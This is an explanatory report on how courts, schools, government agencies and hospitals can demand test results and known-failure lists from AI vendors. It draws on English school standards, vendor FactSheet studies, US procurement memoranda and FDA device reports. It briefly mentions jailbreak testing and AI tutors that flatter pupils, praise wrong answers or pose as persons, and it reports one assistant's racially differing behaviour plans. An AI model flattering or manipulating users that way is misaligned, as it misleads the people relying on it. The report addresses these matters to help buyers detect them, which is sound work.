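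The tests do little to check whether a tool misses adverse authority. This matters because the ABA's model rules require lawyers to tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side hasn't. The Stanford graders counted a partly complete answer as correct, so an answer could leave out the most damaging case and still be marked correct. Like the mental-health details missing from Ontario's medical notes, an omitted case is hard to catch because there is nothing on the page to check.

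A firm can use its own closed matters to test whether a tool finds adverse cases. It could take 30 research questions from past litigation, list the adverse cases that the other side or the judge cited, and count how many the tool finds. Thirty questions won't give a precise rate, but a tool that misses half of these cases would be easy to spot. The firm should first remove client details or confirm that the vendor won't keep them.

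Neither test could detect leaks of confidential information, because a leak wouldn't normally appear in the answer being graded. Singapore's checklist is useful here because it includes questions about whether the firm can set how long the vendor keeps client data and whether anyone can audit its deletion. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard line in the engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer has to find out from the vendor whether the tool learns from users' input.

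### Courts as buyers

Courts have published far more about how other people should use AI than about how to choose AI tools for their own use. By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. Singapore's courts expect anyone who files a document to be ready to explain how they checked any AI-generated content.

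Guidance for judges also concentrates on how they use AI. In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts circulated interim guidance that allows federal courts to use and experiment with AI. It warns against delegating core judicial functions and recommends that users independently verify everything a tool produces. The judiciary's guidance in England and Wales cautions judges against using AI for legal research that they can't verify. Neither gives courts a detailed list of test results to demand from vendors, and detailed procurement guidance from judicial bodies seems to be rare. In the EU, most research tools for judges will count as high-risk from December 2027, which should give courts at least some accuracy figures.

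A court has reasons to demand more from vendors than a law firm would. If a lawyer cites a bad case, the other side has a strong incentive to find the mistake, but if a judge's research tool makes the same mistake, the parties may not learn of it until the judgment and may then have to appeal. A tool could also affect many cases without stating anything false if it tends to find more authority for one side, such as the government or whichever party the question is phrased to favour. Neither the Stanford study nor the Vals reports measured this kind of bias.

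A court could check for it using appeals it has already decided. For each appeal, staff would ask the tool the legal question twice, once as each side would phrase it, and compare the authorities it found with those cited in the published opinion. Recent decisions would be best, because the model may have seen older ones in training. Even a recent opinion may be in the tool's database, so the court should ask the vendor to exclude it from the search. The court should also ask who at the company can see what judges type, because a judge's questions about a pending case could reveal which way the judge is leaning.

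## What can schools and universities require of vendors?

Schools in England have detailed official guidance on what to expect from the AI products they buy, which courts mostly lack. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out safety standards for suppliers to schools and colleges. The department first published them in January 2025 and added four more in January 2026, on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The standards are guidance, though several overlap with laws on data protection, equality and online safety.

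### What the English standards ask for

Suppliers should state what their product is for, such as marking, lesson planning or tutoring, and which pupils it suits, including their age and any special educational needs. They should review that statement whenever they add a feature. They shouldn't exaggerate what the product can do, and should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". A school could quote those words to a vendor that advertises its essay marker as 98% accurate but won't describe the essays used to test it.

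The department also holds the vendor that deals with the school responsible for making sure that companies further up the supply chain meet the standards only they can meet. A vendor whose product uses an OpenAI model therefore can't dismiss a question about harmful content by replying that OpenAI handles the filtering.

Under the testing standard, suppliers should test with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, involve children if the product is for children, and test every new version or model before release. They should also assess each product's risks and have a formal way of handling complaints. But the department doesn't specify how much testing is sufficient, who should do it or what error rate is acceptable. It also doesn't ask suppliers to publish test results or a list of known failures.

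It calls on suppliers of tools for pupils to publish records of expert oversight, a plan for monitoring the product's effects on child development, and a protocol for mental health crises. Schools can ask suppliers for each of these by name.

The standards are much more specific about failure categories. The last column of this table gives results that a school could request but the department doesn't require.

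| Category | What the product should do | A result to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and misspelt words | Harmful answers per 1,000 attempts, with long conversations counted separately |
| Security | Resist "jailbreaking", meaning attempts to get round its restrictions | Share of attempts that succeeded, and how many tries each tester had |
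| Cognitive development | Start with hints and give a full solution only after a genuine attempt | How often it gave the solution too early |
| Emotional and social development | Avoid posing as a person or seeking a personal relationship, and limit time spent on it | How often it claimed to have feelings or invited a pupil to confide in it |
| Mental health | Detect signs of distress and direct the pupil to human help | Distressed pupils missed, and false alarms |
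| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, unjustified confidence and pressure to keep using it | How often it praised a wrong answer |

Teachers can check some of this themselves. When a pupil asks for the solution to an equation, a maths tutor that meets the cognitive standard will ask the pupil to try a first step, offer a hint, and hold back the full solution until the pupil has made a real attempt. A teacher could spend half an hour asking for the answer in different ways and count how often the tutor provides it.

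The mental health standard is harder to check, and a product could meet it while making a school's job harder. The department wants products to look for signs such as mentions of self-harm, sudden increases in night-time use and repeated refusals to end a session, and to alert the school's safeguarding lead where appropriate. Suppose that 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in distress in a given week. A tool that detects nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other pupils will produce about 59 alerts, about 50 of them false. The standards don't require a false-alarm rate, so the school should get one before it relies on the alerts.

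Most of the child-specific categories apply only to tools that pupils use themselves. A tool used only by teachers must meet the standards on security, privacy, intellectual property, testing, governance and manipulation. None of these specifically covers factual errors or unfair marks, although the department expects products to "consistently perform as intended". An English school buying an essay marker, a type of tool the EU's AI Act will usually treat as high-risk, therefore has to ask for accuracy figures on its own initiative.

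### Does anyone check compliance?

For now, suppliers assess themselves. The department "continues to encourage industry" to comply, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*. A minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, was more emphatic in a March 2026 answer about AI safety in schools. She described the standards as strict safeguards but didn't mention any compliance checks (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2026). She also cited the EdTech Testbeds programme, which tests products in schools to measure their effects on workload, learning and inclusion. That could produce useful evidence, but it wouldn't show whether a product meets the standards.

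Teachmate, which sells AI tools for teachers and reports that 2,300 schools use its platform, has published a declaration that goes through the standards one by one. Teachmate correctly says that several don't apply because pupils don't use the platform. It describes a "rigorous" testing process in which teachers and specialist user groups try each tool, and someone signs off its quality before release.

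This gives a school part of the evaluation provenance, since it identifies the kinds of people who did the testing. But Teachmate doesn't disclose how many testers there were, what tasks they tried, what errors they found or which versions they tested. Its answer on manipulation covers social pressure, advertising and attempts to keep people on the platform, but not flattery or unjustified confidence. Unjustified confidence may be the most important part of that standard for a teacher-facing tool, because a teacher in a hurry could easily pass on a worksheet that presents a false claim as certain.

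Teachmate's chief executive and chief technology officer also helped the department develop the standards. The department had worked with Google and Microsoft on the earlier safety framework, according to the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*. Consulting companies that know what is technically possible makes sense, but schools should know that some suppliers are assessing themselves against standards they helped to write.

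Other declarations are similar. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI* marks the product as "Aligned" on filtering, monitoring and security, with a short note beside each. Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards* makes a stronger claim for Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials. Any of these companies may have excellent test results, but a school can't tell that from a status label.

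On 10 November 2026 the Department for Education began consulting on a certification scheme for education technology, which it would run itself. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few suppliers join. The scheme would cover more than AI, and Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) lists AI tutors, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, and the systems that hold school records. The department lists the consultation as open, so schools can still use it to ask for certificates to come with the test results.

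The UK Safer Internet Centre already runs a narrower scheme, which accredits filtering systems for schools by assessing providers against set standards. Powell cautions in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that accreditation is "not a guarantee" and doesn't cover monitoring, so schools still need to test what they use.

### What auditors found behind the paperwork

Schools will learn much more from a certificate if the department tests the products than if it only reads suppliers' documents. The EDDS Institute argued this in written evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee in May 2026, drawing on its audits of ten widely used education platforms between September and December 2025.

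The auditors read each vendor's documents, inspected the technology, watched a demonstration of it and assessed how the company was organised. They compared the vendor's claims with what they saw and graded findings as demonstrated, partial or not evidenced in eight areas, including cybersecurity, safeguarding and AI governance. A strong result in one area couldn't make up for a failure in another. If a vendor restricted access, EDDS counted that as a risk.

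Its main finding was that vendors typically demonstrated compliance with documents and policy statements rather than controls the auditors could verify. In several cases, vendors whose systems processed children's data couldn't produce evidence of basics such as a completed data protection impact assessment (a legally required analysis of privacy risks), cybersecurity testing or safeguarding controls. Rules for managing AI features were often underdeveloped or missing.

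The evidence to Parliament doesn't include the number of platforms that passed, failed or had each problem. EDDS also withheld the vendors' names, citing legal and market sensitivity, so a school can't find out whether it uses one of the ten. Because EDDS audited so few platforms and gave no account of how it chose them, the audits can show that these problems exist but not how common they are across the market.

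EDDS published scorecards for two unnamed vendors. It rated both "strong" on cybersecurity, but each had a weakness that a school would miss if it read only the ratings. Vendor A sells maths and spelling games for children aged about 5 to 14. EDDS noted that it had limited documented penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Vendor B's platform stores observations of young children and uses AI to turn them into summaries and developmental reports. Users needed only one form of identification to log in.

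The audits didn't test AI accuracy either. EDDS rated Vendor B's AI governance "moderate", but a nursery would also want to know how often the AI summaries misreport what staff wrote about a child.

EDDS has a commercial interest in its main recommendation, independent audits. It is a community-interest company (a UK form of business set up to benefit the public) founded by the researcher Velislava Hillman, according to NEPC's *Velislava Hillman*. It offers nine product certifications with EdTech Impact and has agreed to do paid security audits for a schools' network. It doesn't disclose in its evidence who paid for the ten audits. None of this makes the findings wrong, but readers should be able to ask the same questions of an auditor as of a vendor.

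The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law and doesn't sell audits, found related problems when it audited 28 education technology providers in 2024 and 2025. It published the common findings in *Edtech examined* (2026). Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* reports that almost 70% of the providers failed to recognise when they had become legally responsible for deciding how to use children's data. Nearly three quarters couldn't prove that their additional uses of data were fair, according to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*.

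These audits covered data protection, so they support EDDS's findings on privacy much more than those on AI or safeguarding. The providers also volunteered, so the rest of the market may be worse. Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit* explains that the ICO made 596 recommendations and gave each company a confidential report. A school can ask a vendor whether it was one of the 28 and, if so, ask to see its report and evidence of what it has fixed.

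### Questionnaires and certificates in the US

US universities rely heavily on a questionnaire called HECVAT. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* describes it as a single form for a company to set out its cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance practices. Version 4, released in February 2025, has new and updated questions on AI (EDUCAUSE Review, *HECVAT 4*, 2025). They cover, for example, whether a customer can switch off the AI features and whether the vendor checks the data used to train a language model.

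Vendors fill in the HECVAT questionnaire themselves. A university's security staff may question the answers or ask for proof, but the questionnaire doesn't come with an outside audit. Universities can make a completed form a condition of sale, and the University of Massachusetts requires one from every supplier of an AI or machine-learning product. Completed forms were also listed in a shared index until July 2025. According to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*, institutions and vendors now exchange the forms directly, so each university has to ask for its own copy.

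HECVAT helps universities find out where students' data goes and who can access it, but it's a poor substitute for testing the AI's output. A vendor could give reassuring answers about security and training data without disclosing how often its chemistry tutor balances equations incorrectly. A university that wants such figures should add its own questions, starting with the failures that would matter most to its students.

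School networks have similar forms. Access 4 Learning, a non-profit whose members include schools, education ministries and software vendors, maintains GESS, a set of security controls for school products. Vendors used to assess themselves against it. In May 2026 Access 4 Learning announced that EDDS would start offering audits later in the year, with evidence checks, traffic-light scores and a 12-month certificate (A4L (2026)). An outsider would then verify the vendor's answers, but the vendor would pay for the audit, and it would cover cybersecurity and data protection.

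Product certificates can be equally narrow. FlowPath (2026) announced that it had earned a data privacy certificate from 1EdTech, an education technology consortium, after a review of its data handling, security safeguards and data sharing with other companies. A review by someone other than the vendor is better than a self-declaration, but a school couldn't use the same certificate to judge whether an AI tutor's explanations were correct.

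State rules also focus on data. New York's student privacy law requires contracts with vendors that receive students' personal information to include a data security and privacy plan. The vendor describes its own safeguards, and the district has to decide whether they are good enough. Ohio required school districts to adopt AI policies by July 2026, but a policy on how schools use AI doesn't require a vendor to publish test results. A district can set stricter conditions in its own purchasing rules.

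### A test that compared pupils

Some failures show up only when many answers are compared. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, assessed four AI assistants for teachers. In one test, it asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for plans to help a pupil who was behaving aggressively. It changed only the pupil's name between requests, using 50 names associated with white Americans and 50 with Black Americans.

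Not every plan looked unfair on its own, but Common Sense Media found differences when it compared the two groups. For example, Gemini's plan for "Annie" emphasised calm responses that wouldn't escalate the situation, while its plan for "Lakeesha" called for "immediate" responses. Both companies said they couldn't reproduce the findings, and Google turned off the shortcut that generated such plans during further testing.

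A teacher who requests one plan for one pupil can't notice this pattern, and checking every output by hand won't catch it, so vendors should test for this kind of failure. The vendor could run the same comparison on each new version and disclose the prompts, the number of plans, the scoring rules and the result for each group. With those details, a school district could repeat the test, and a disagreement like this one would be much easier to settle. A test with fifty names in each group could reveal a large difference but might easily miss a small one.

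### What disclosure would have shown Los Angeles

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to be a personal assistant for pupils and their families. The start-up AllHere had built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. Three months later AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district, which had paid about $3 million, took the chatbot offline. A former AllHere engineer told the news site The 74 that Ed had shared pupils' personal information with outside companies unnecessarily and processed some of it overseas, against the district's rules.

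If the district had demanded a full account of Ed's testing, it could have learned who had tried the chatbot before launch, with how many pupils, and what had gone wrong. It might also have found the privacy problem if it had seen a record of the data Ed sent to each company. But a questionnaire would have worked only if AllHere had answered honestly. An outside tester with access to the software could have checked what information it was sending.

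To find out that its supplier was running out of money, the district would have needed AllHere's accounts and references from other customers. Even complete safety disclosures wouldn't have shown this. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors, alleging that she had greatly inflated its revenue and claimed contracts with school systems in New York City and Atlanta that didn't exist. If Los Angeles heard the same claims, it could have checked them by calling those two school systems.

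## Do vendors answer when public buyers ask?

Before they buy, US cities, states and federal agencies also ask AI vendors to describe their testing. Vendors usually reply, but in the most detailed study of their replies, they often explained clearly what a product was for and rarely explained how well it worked.

### What the purchasing rules ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, has issued two memoranda that tell federal agencies how to buy AI. The more useful one on testing is Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. (Russell Vought is OMB's director.)

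Under M-25-22, agencies must, as far as practicable, test products before choosing one, and their contracts must let them keep evaluating it afterwards. For its own evaluations, an agency must use data it defined itself. The data should resemble what the tool will handle in use, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. An agency can let the vendor run the tests instead, but must monitor them closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. The contract must also set out the vendor's testing procedures, and can't stop the agency from sharing them or the results internally.

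A hospital could copy this approach by setting aside 200 recent discharges, running the tool on them without letting the vendor keep the records, and having two pharmacists check the summaries for missing allergies. The vendor couldn't tune the tool to those records, and the hospital would know who graded the results.

The second memorandum, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, is narrower. It carries out an executive order requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guides for users, and a way to report outputs that break these principles. They don't have to ask for test results, but an agency that wants more assurance can request the results and methods of bias tests, benchmark scores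 for accuracy and honesty, and a description of any controls the vendor added to another company's model.

A vendor could therefore meet much of the minimum by forwarding the upstream developer's documents, which don't cover the finished tool. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

Both memoranda appear to be in force in December 2026. M-25-22 has applied to new invitations to bid since the end of September 2025, and *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (Timm, 2026) still treats it as current. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon procurement official told buyers in October 2026 that compliance was mandatory and gave them template wording. The memoranda bind the executive branch, so a Veterans Affairs hospital has to follow them,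 but a private hospital, a state university or a court doesn't.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, has added its own contract clause, effective 19 October 2026. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). This requirement is closer to a list of known failures than anything in the two memoranda. But it covers only changes for the worse, so a contractor needn't report a fault the tool has always had.

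European public bodies can use the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI, which have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other tools. Under the full version, the supplier must give the buyer the technical documentation, which the AI Act only requires vendors to show to authorities and notified bodies. IEEE 3119, a voluntary 2025 standard from the engineering association IEEE, describes a purchasing process for buyers rather than a form for vendors to fill in.

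US local governments have their own form, the AI FactSheet, from the GovAI Coalition. State and local governments started the coalition in 2023, and it now has more than 600 public bodies as members. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions.

| Instrument | Who evaluated the tool | Which failures the tests covered | Which failures are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (binds US agencies) | The agency, with its own data, or the vendor under close monitoring | The agency decides | No list required |
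| M-26-04 (binds US agencies) | Not asked directly | Bias and accuracy, if the agency asks | Whatever risks the developer's card lists |
| EU model clauses, full version (voluntary) | Partly, through the technical documentation | Yes, through the technical documentation | Partly, through the same documents |
| IEEE 3119 (voluntary) | The buyer decides what to ask | The buyer decides | The buyer decides |
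| GovAI FactSheet (voluntary) | A question about independent evaluations | Questions about performance and bias | A question about poor operating conditions |

### What 39 completed FactSheets contained

The study of FactSheets by Kuehnert and colleagues is the best evidence on how vendors respond. They collected 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies for about 20 hours in total.

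Two of the researchers independently scored the forms on a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and then settled their disagreements. For performance, a vendor got 1 if it offered only reassurance, such as a claim of "high accuracy based on internal validation tests". It got 2 if it gave some information about its testing, such as a result without a method. One vendor, for example, reported 79.5% precision against a target of 90%. To get 3, a vendor had to describe its method and results, who ran the evaluation, and when and how it retests the product.

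None of the 39 vendors scored 3 for performance, so none gave anything close to full evaluation provenance. Twenty-one reported no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a metric without giving a number. (Elsewhere the paper counts 22 forms with the lowest evaluation score. It doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter.) No reported evaluation used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't rerun one or compare two products on the same cases.

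Vendors did better at describing their products' intended uses and limits, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 vendors scored 1 and 10 scored 2. One vendor in the lowest group wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

Some vendors answered the performance question with business results. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A city would want to know that, but a tool that saves time can still put false statements in the reports.

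Vendors also gave vague replies to questions that might have revealed known failures. Asked when its product works poorly, one vendor wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". Another mentioned "edge cases" without defining them. When asked about their responsible AI strategy, many vendors left the box blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not how good their products are. A vendor with excellent test results could have scored 1 by leaving them out. Scoring took some judgement because the rubric wasn't designed for a form with 23 separate questions.

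### Why the answers were thin

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about who would read the forms. The coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry, and public-records laws can force an agency to release other documents it holds. One vendor said that "everything's FOIAed" (a reference to the Freedom of Information Act) and that what a company writes "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another didn't want to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Smaller companies without lawyers were especially cautious about legal exposure.

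Vendors also said they couldn't disclose what upstream developers hadn't told them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' trade association, made the same complaint in August 2026 about GSA's draft clause for federal purchasing. It argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". The draft would have required contractors to certify whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies, which model providers typically don't tell their customers. The association wanted contractors to be excused when a provider refuses to cooperate.

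GSA accepted some of the industry's objections. Under the final clause, Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*, the requirements apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. But the main contractor remains responsible for compliance, and its duty to vet AI subcontractors has risen from "due diligence" in the draft to "best efforts". Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the government's unbiased AI principles on request, according to Will.

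Vendors do depend on model developers such as OpenAI for some information, but that doesn't explain the missing performance results. A vendor that sells a tool for reviewing building permits can run it on 200 old applications and count the mistakes without OpenAI's help. Trade secrets don't fully explain the missing results either, because an error rate reveals much less about how a product works than its prompts would.

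Marketing probably explains more of it. Several vendors treated the FactSheet as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Reporting an actual error rate is poor advertising if every competitor just claims "high accuracy". Most of the vendors interviewed said they supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would help good products stand out. But the first vendor to publish its failures takes a risk it wouldn't face if all its competitors had to publish theirs.

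Buyers gave vendors little reason to write more. The coalition's reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate or technically sound. Some buyers didn't want more detail. A finance specialist at a small city told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical", and asked only how the AI would solve the problem.

A blank performance box could mean that the vendor never tested the product, that it got a bad result, or that its lawyer advised against publishing a good one. The researchers didn't try to infer vendors' motives from the forms, so a buyer has to ask the vendor why the box is blank.

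### Do hospitals, law firms and schools face the same problem?

The FactSheets covered products for local government, such as chatbots for residents and software that spots run-down buildings. All nine vendor interviewees worked at companies with 200 people or fewer. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a hospital's sepsis model or a law firm's research tool.

Some vendors that sell to professionals will probably answer more fully. A company that has taken a medical device through FDA review has already prepared test evidence, even if it has published little of it. Private hospitals and law firms can also sign confidentiality agreements without worrying about public-records laws, which removes one of vendors' main objections to disclosure. State universities, public schools and courts may not be able to promise the same confidentiality.

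Other causes apply more directly to vendors of professional tools, which also build on general models and want to impress customers. The Stanford researchers found similar gaps in vendors' public statements about legal research tools, and the English school suppliers' declarations have them too. The vendors in the FactSheet study had chosen to join a disclosure scheme, so companies that avoid such schemes might disclose even less.

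### Can a thin answer start a useful conversation?

Kuehnert and colleagues still see value in the FactSheet, mainly because it starts a relationship in which the vendor gradually discloses more. TechBetter's *New research*, a newsletter by one of the co-authors, goes further and describes such forms as tools for building trust, not for checking compliance or quality.

In one interview, a city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". Even a vague answer can show a buyer what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city could ask who reviews the outputs, what share they see and how many they rejected last month. If the vendor can't answer, the review may do little to manage bias.

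Still, the study doesn't show how often such conversations produce test results. The researchers recruited people who were already active in the coalition or connected to it, and didn't compare them with buyers who skipped the form and called the vendor. They also partnered with the coalition's leadership, although their findings about the form were unfavorable.

Buyers also need someone who knows which follow-up questions to ask. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some federal officials reported difficulty getting data scientists and other technical experts to evaluate proposals. A rural clinic or a small school district will usually find this even harder. If a vendor explains its testing only in a phone call, the next buyer has to ask again, which a public registry could prevent.

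The researchers seem to recognise these limits. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest that governments also use independent audits, trial runs or their own tests. They also suggest that public buyers share their experiences of particular products, which would help when a vendor gives an answer to only one buyer.

### Would confidential, scored or mandatory answers be better?

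Confidential disclosure would address vendors' fear of competitors. Some of the 39 forms had restricted access, so the researchers could have checked whether vendors wrote more when fewer people could read the answers. They didn't report that comparison, which would take little work and be quite informative.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that vendors disclose more when the information stays confidential. Manufacturers give the FDA far more than appears in its public summaries, and some upstream developers share details with government safety institutes that they leave out of their public cards. But a single clinic lacks the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. Confidentiality also prevents outside researchers and other buyers from checking the information.

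Scoring the answers would give vendors a commercial reason to write better ones. M-26-04 allows agencies to count disclosures when they compare offers, if they announce this in the invitation to bid. The weighting matters a lot, and Ontario gave accuracy almost no weight when it bought AI scribes. But rewarding the highest reported accuracy could give vendors a reason to choose easy test cases. A buyer would do better to give points for how fully a vendor documents its tests, and to judge accuracy on cases the vendor hasn't seen. Kuehnert and colleagues planned to ask interviewees about badges that would reward good FactSheets, but they didn't test whether badges change what vendors write.

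The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing contracts. This would reach vendors that now refuse to fill in any form, but it might not improve the answers. Vendors already have to complete a FactSheet to join the GovAI Coalition, and the coalition's registry form includes a pledge to keep the FactSheet up to date, but the answers still gave little detail. The US rule on health-record software had a similar weakness, since vendors could mark every field about external validation as unavailable.

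Newer forms may also neglect performance testing. In July, GovRAMP (2026) published an AI self-reporting form for companies that sell to governments. It has sections on data protection, administrative controls, oversight and risks, but none devoted to performance testing.

More specific questions would probably help more than making the same form mandatory. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether companies respond better to precise requirements, using a New York City law that specifies how audits of hiring software must measure bias. A vendor can answer the FactSheet's question "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" by saying that accuracy is high. A mandatory form could instead have separate boxes for the version tested, the number of cases, the number with a serious error, and the name and employer of whoever graded them. A vendor that had never tested its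 product would have to enter zero cases, and the buyer would know to run its own test before signing.

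## How can buyers learn about known failures?

Even a vendor that has never run a formal test learns about failures from its customers. A hospital might complain that a summary left out an allergy, or a law firm that the tool cited an overruled case. The vendor's support log may be the best record of how the product fails in real use, but prospective buyers seldom see it.

### What a usable list contains

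A known-failure list turns those complaints, along with the vendor's own test findings, into entries that a buyer can act on. This one is invented, for the tool that drafts discharge summaries:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Failure category | Omitted drug allergy |
| Triggering conditions | The allergy appears only in a scanned letter, not in the record's allergy field |
| Affected versions | 4.0 to 4.2; earlier versions not tested |
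| Frequency | 14 of 350 summaries for patients with such a letter |
| Severity | High: the next doctor could prescribe the drug |
| Workaround | Check scanned letters before signing |
| Status | Less frequent in 4.3 (3 of 350); last checked in November 2026 |
| Reported by | A customer hospital; the vendor then reproduced it |

The frequency line is the easiest to misread. Fourteen in 350 is 4%, but that rate applies only to patients whose allergy appears in a scanned letter. If one patient in 50 has such a letter, the failure affects about 8 in 10,000 discharges. The vendor could truthfully quote either figure. A doctor discharging one of these patients needs the 4% figure, while a hospital estimating its yearly errors needs the rate across all discharges.

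A complaint count alone doesn't show how many summaries the tool produced. The vendor can include that total, for example "six complaints from about 40,000 summaries", as long as it labels this a minimum failure rate, because people don't complain about omissions they haven't noticed.

The last line shows how well the vendor's own testing works. If customers found nearly every failure on the list, the vendor's tests probably aren't catching much. Customers' reports are still necessary when a vendor has automated monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

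### Why software errata are only a partial model

Chip makers have long published errata, which are numbered lists of a processor's design faults that give each fault's effects, workaround and any planned fix. In software security, the CVE programme gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifying number, and databases built on it list the affected versions and a severity score. A hospital's IT department can look up a product in these databases without asking the vendor.

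AI vendors could copy this format. It would work unchanged for an ordinary bug, such as a broken login page, which usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps. But an AI tool may omit the allergy in 4% of similar cases, and may write both a good summary and a bad one from the same record. A vendor that can't reproduce a complaint therefore hasn't shown that the customer was wrong.

It's also harder to tell whether an AI failure has been fixed. Suppose the vendor changes its prompt, retests 50 suitable records and finds no omissions. If the true omission rate is still 4%, the vendor would get that result about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). It would need to test 74 records without finding an omission to bring that chance below 5%.

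The failure may also come back when the vendor edits the prompt for another reason or the upstream developer updates the model. The vendor should therefore keep the cases that exposed the failure and rerun them on every release. Updates are common even among regulated products. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software-version updates.

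The number of entries on a vendor's list of known failures means little, because vendors can group the same failures differently. One vendor might list "omitted information" once, while another might have separate entries for omitted allergies, doses and follow-up appointments. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

### FDA reports and recalls

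The FDA's MAUDE database is the nearest thing to a public list of medical device failures. It holds reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers must report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two product types accounted for 63% of the reports, one a system that identifies microbes and the other a blood glucose meter. (The paper's text puts the share from fewer than five devices above 98%, but its own breakdown gives about 82% for the top four product types.)

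A device with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. Many of the glucose meter's reports described mistakes by users, such as using expired test strips, and the researchers point out that some manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. The reports also lack basic facts. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Two reports were filed as deaths, but the device apparently didn't cause either one.

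Reports on single patients can't capture some AI failures. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That may be a good prediction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device predicts 80% for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but a doctor who sees one of those patients has nothing to report.

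A newer count has the same weaknesses. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One of the devices, the TruDi Navigation System, shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before it gained AI features, and at least 100 since. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. Without the number of operations in each period, nobody can tell from the reports whether the AI made the device less safe.

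Recalls are better evidence, because they normally mean the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. For software, the correction may be an update instead of a withdrawal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recall events involving 60 of 950 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

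In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. They also found a higher risk of recall for devices without public information about clinical studies, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference.

Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries. MAUDE alone flagged 36 devices, the European notices alone flagged 25, and both flagged 16. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A hospital should therefore check MAUDE, the European notices and the FDA's recall database.

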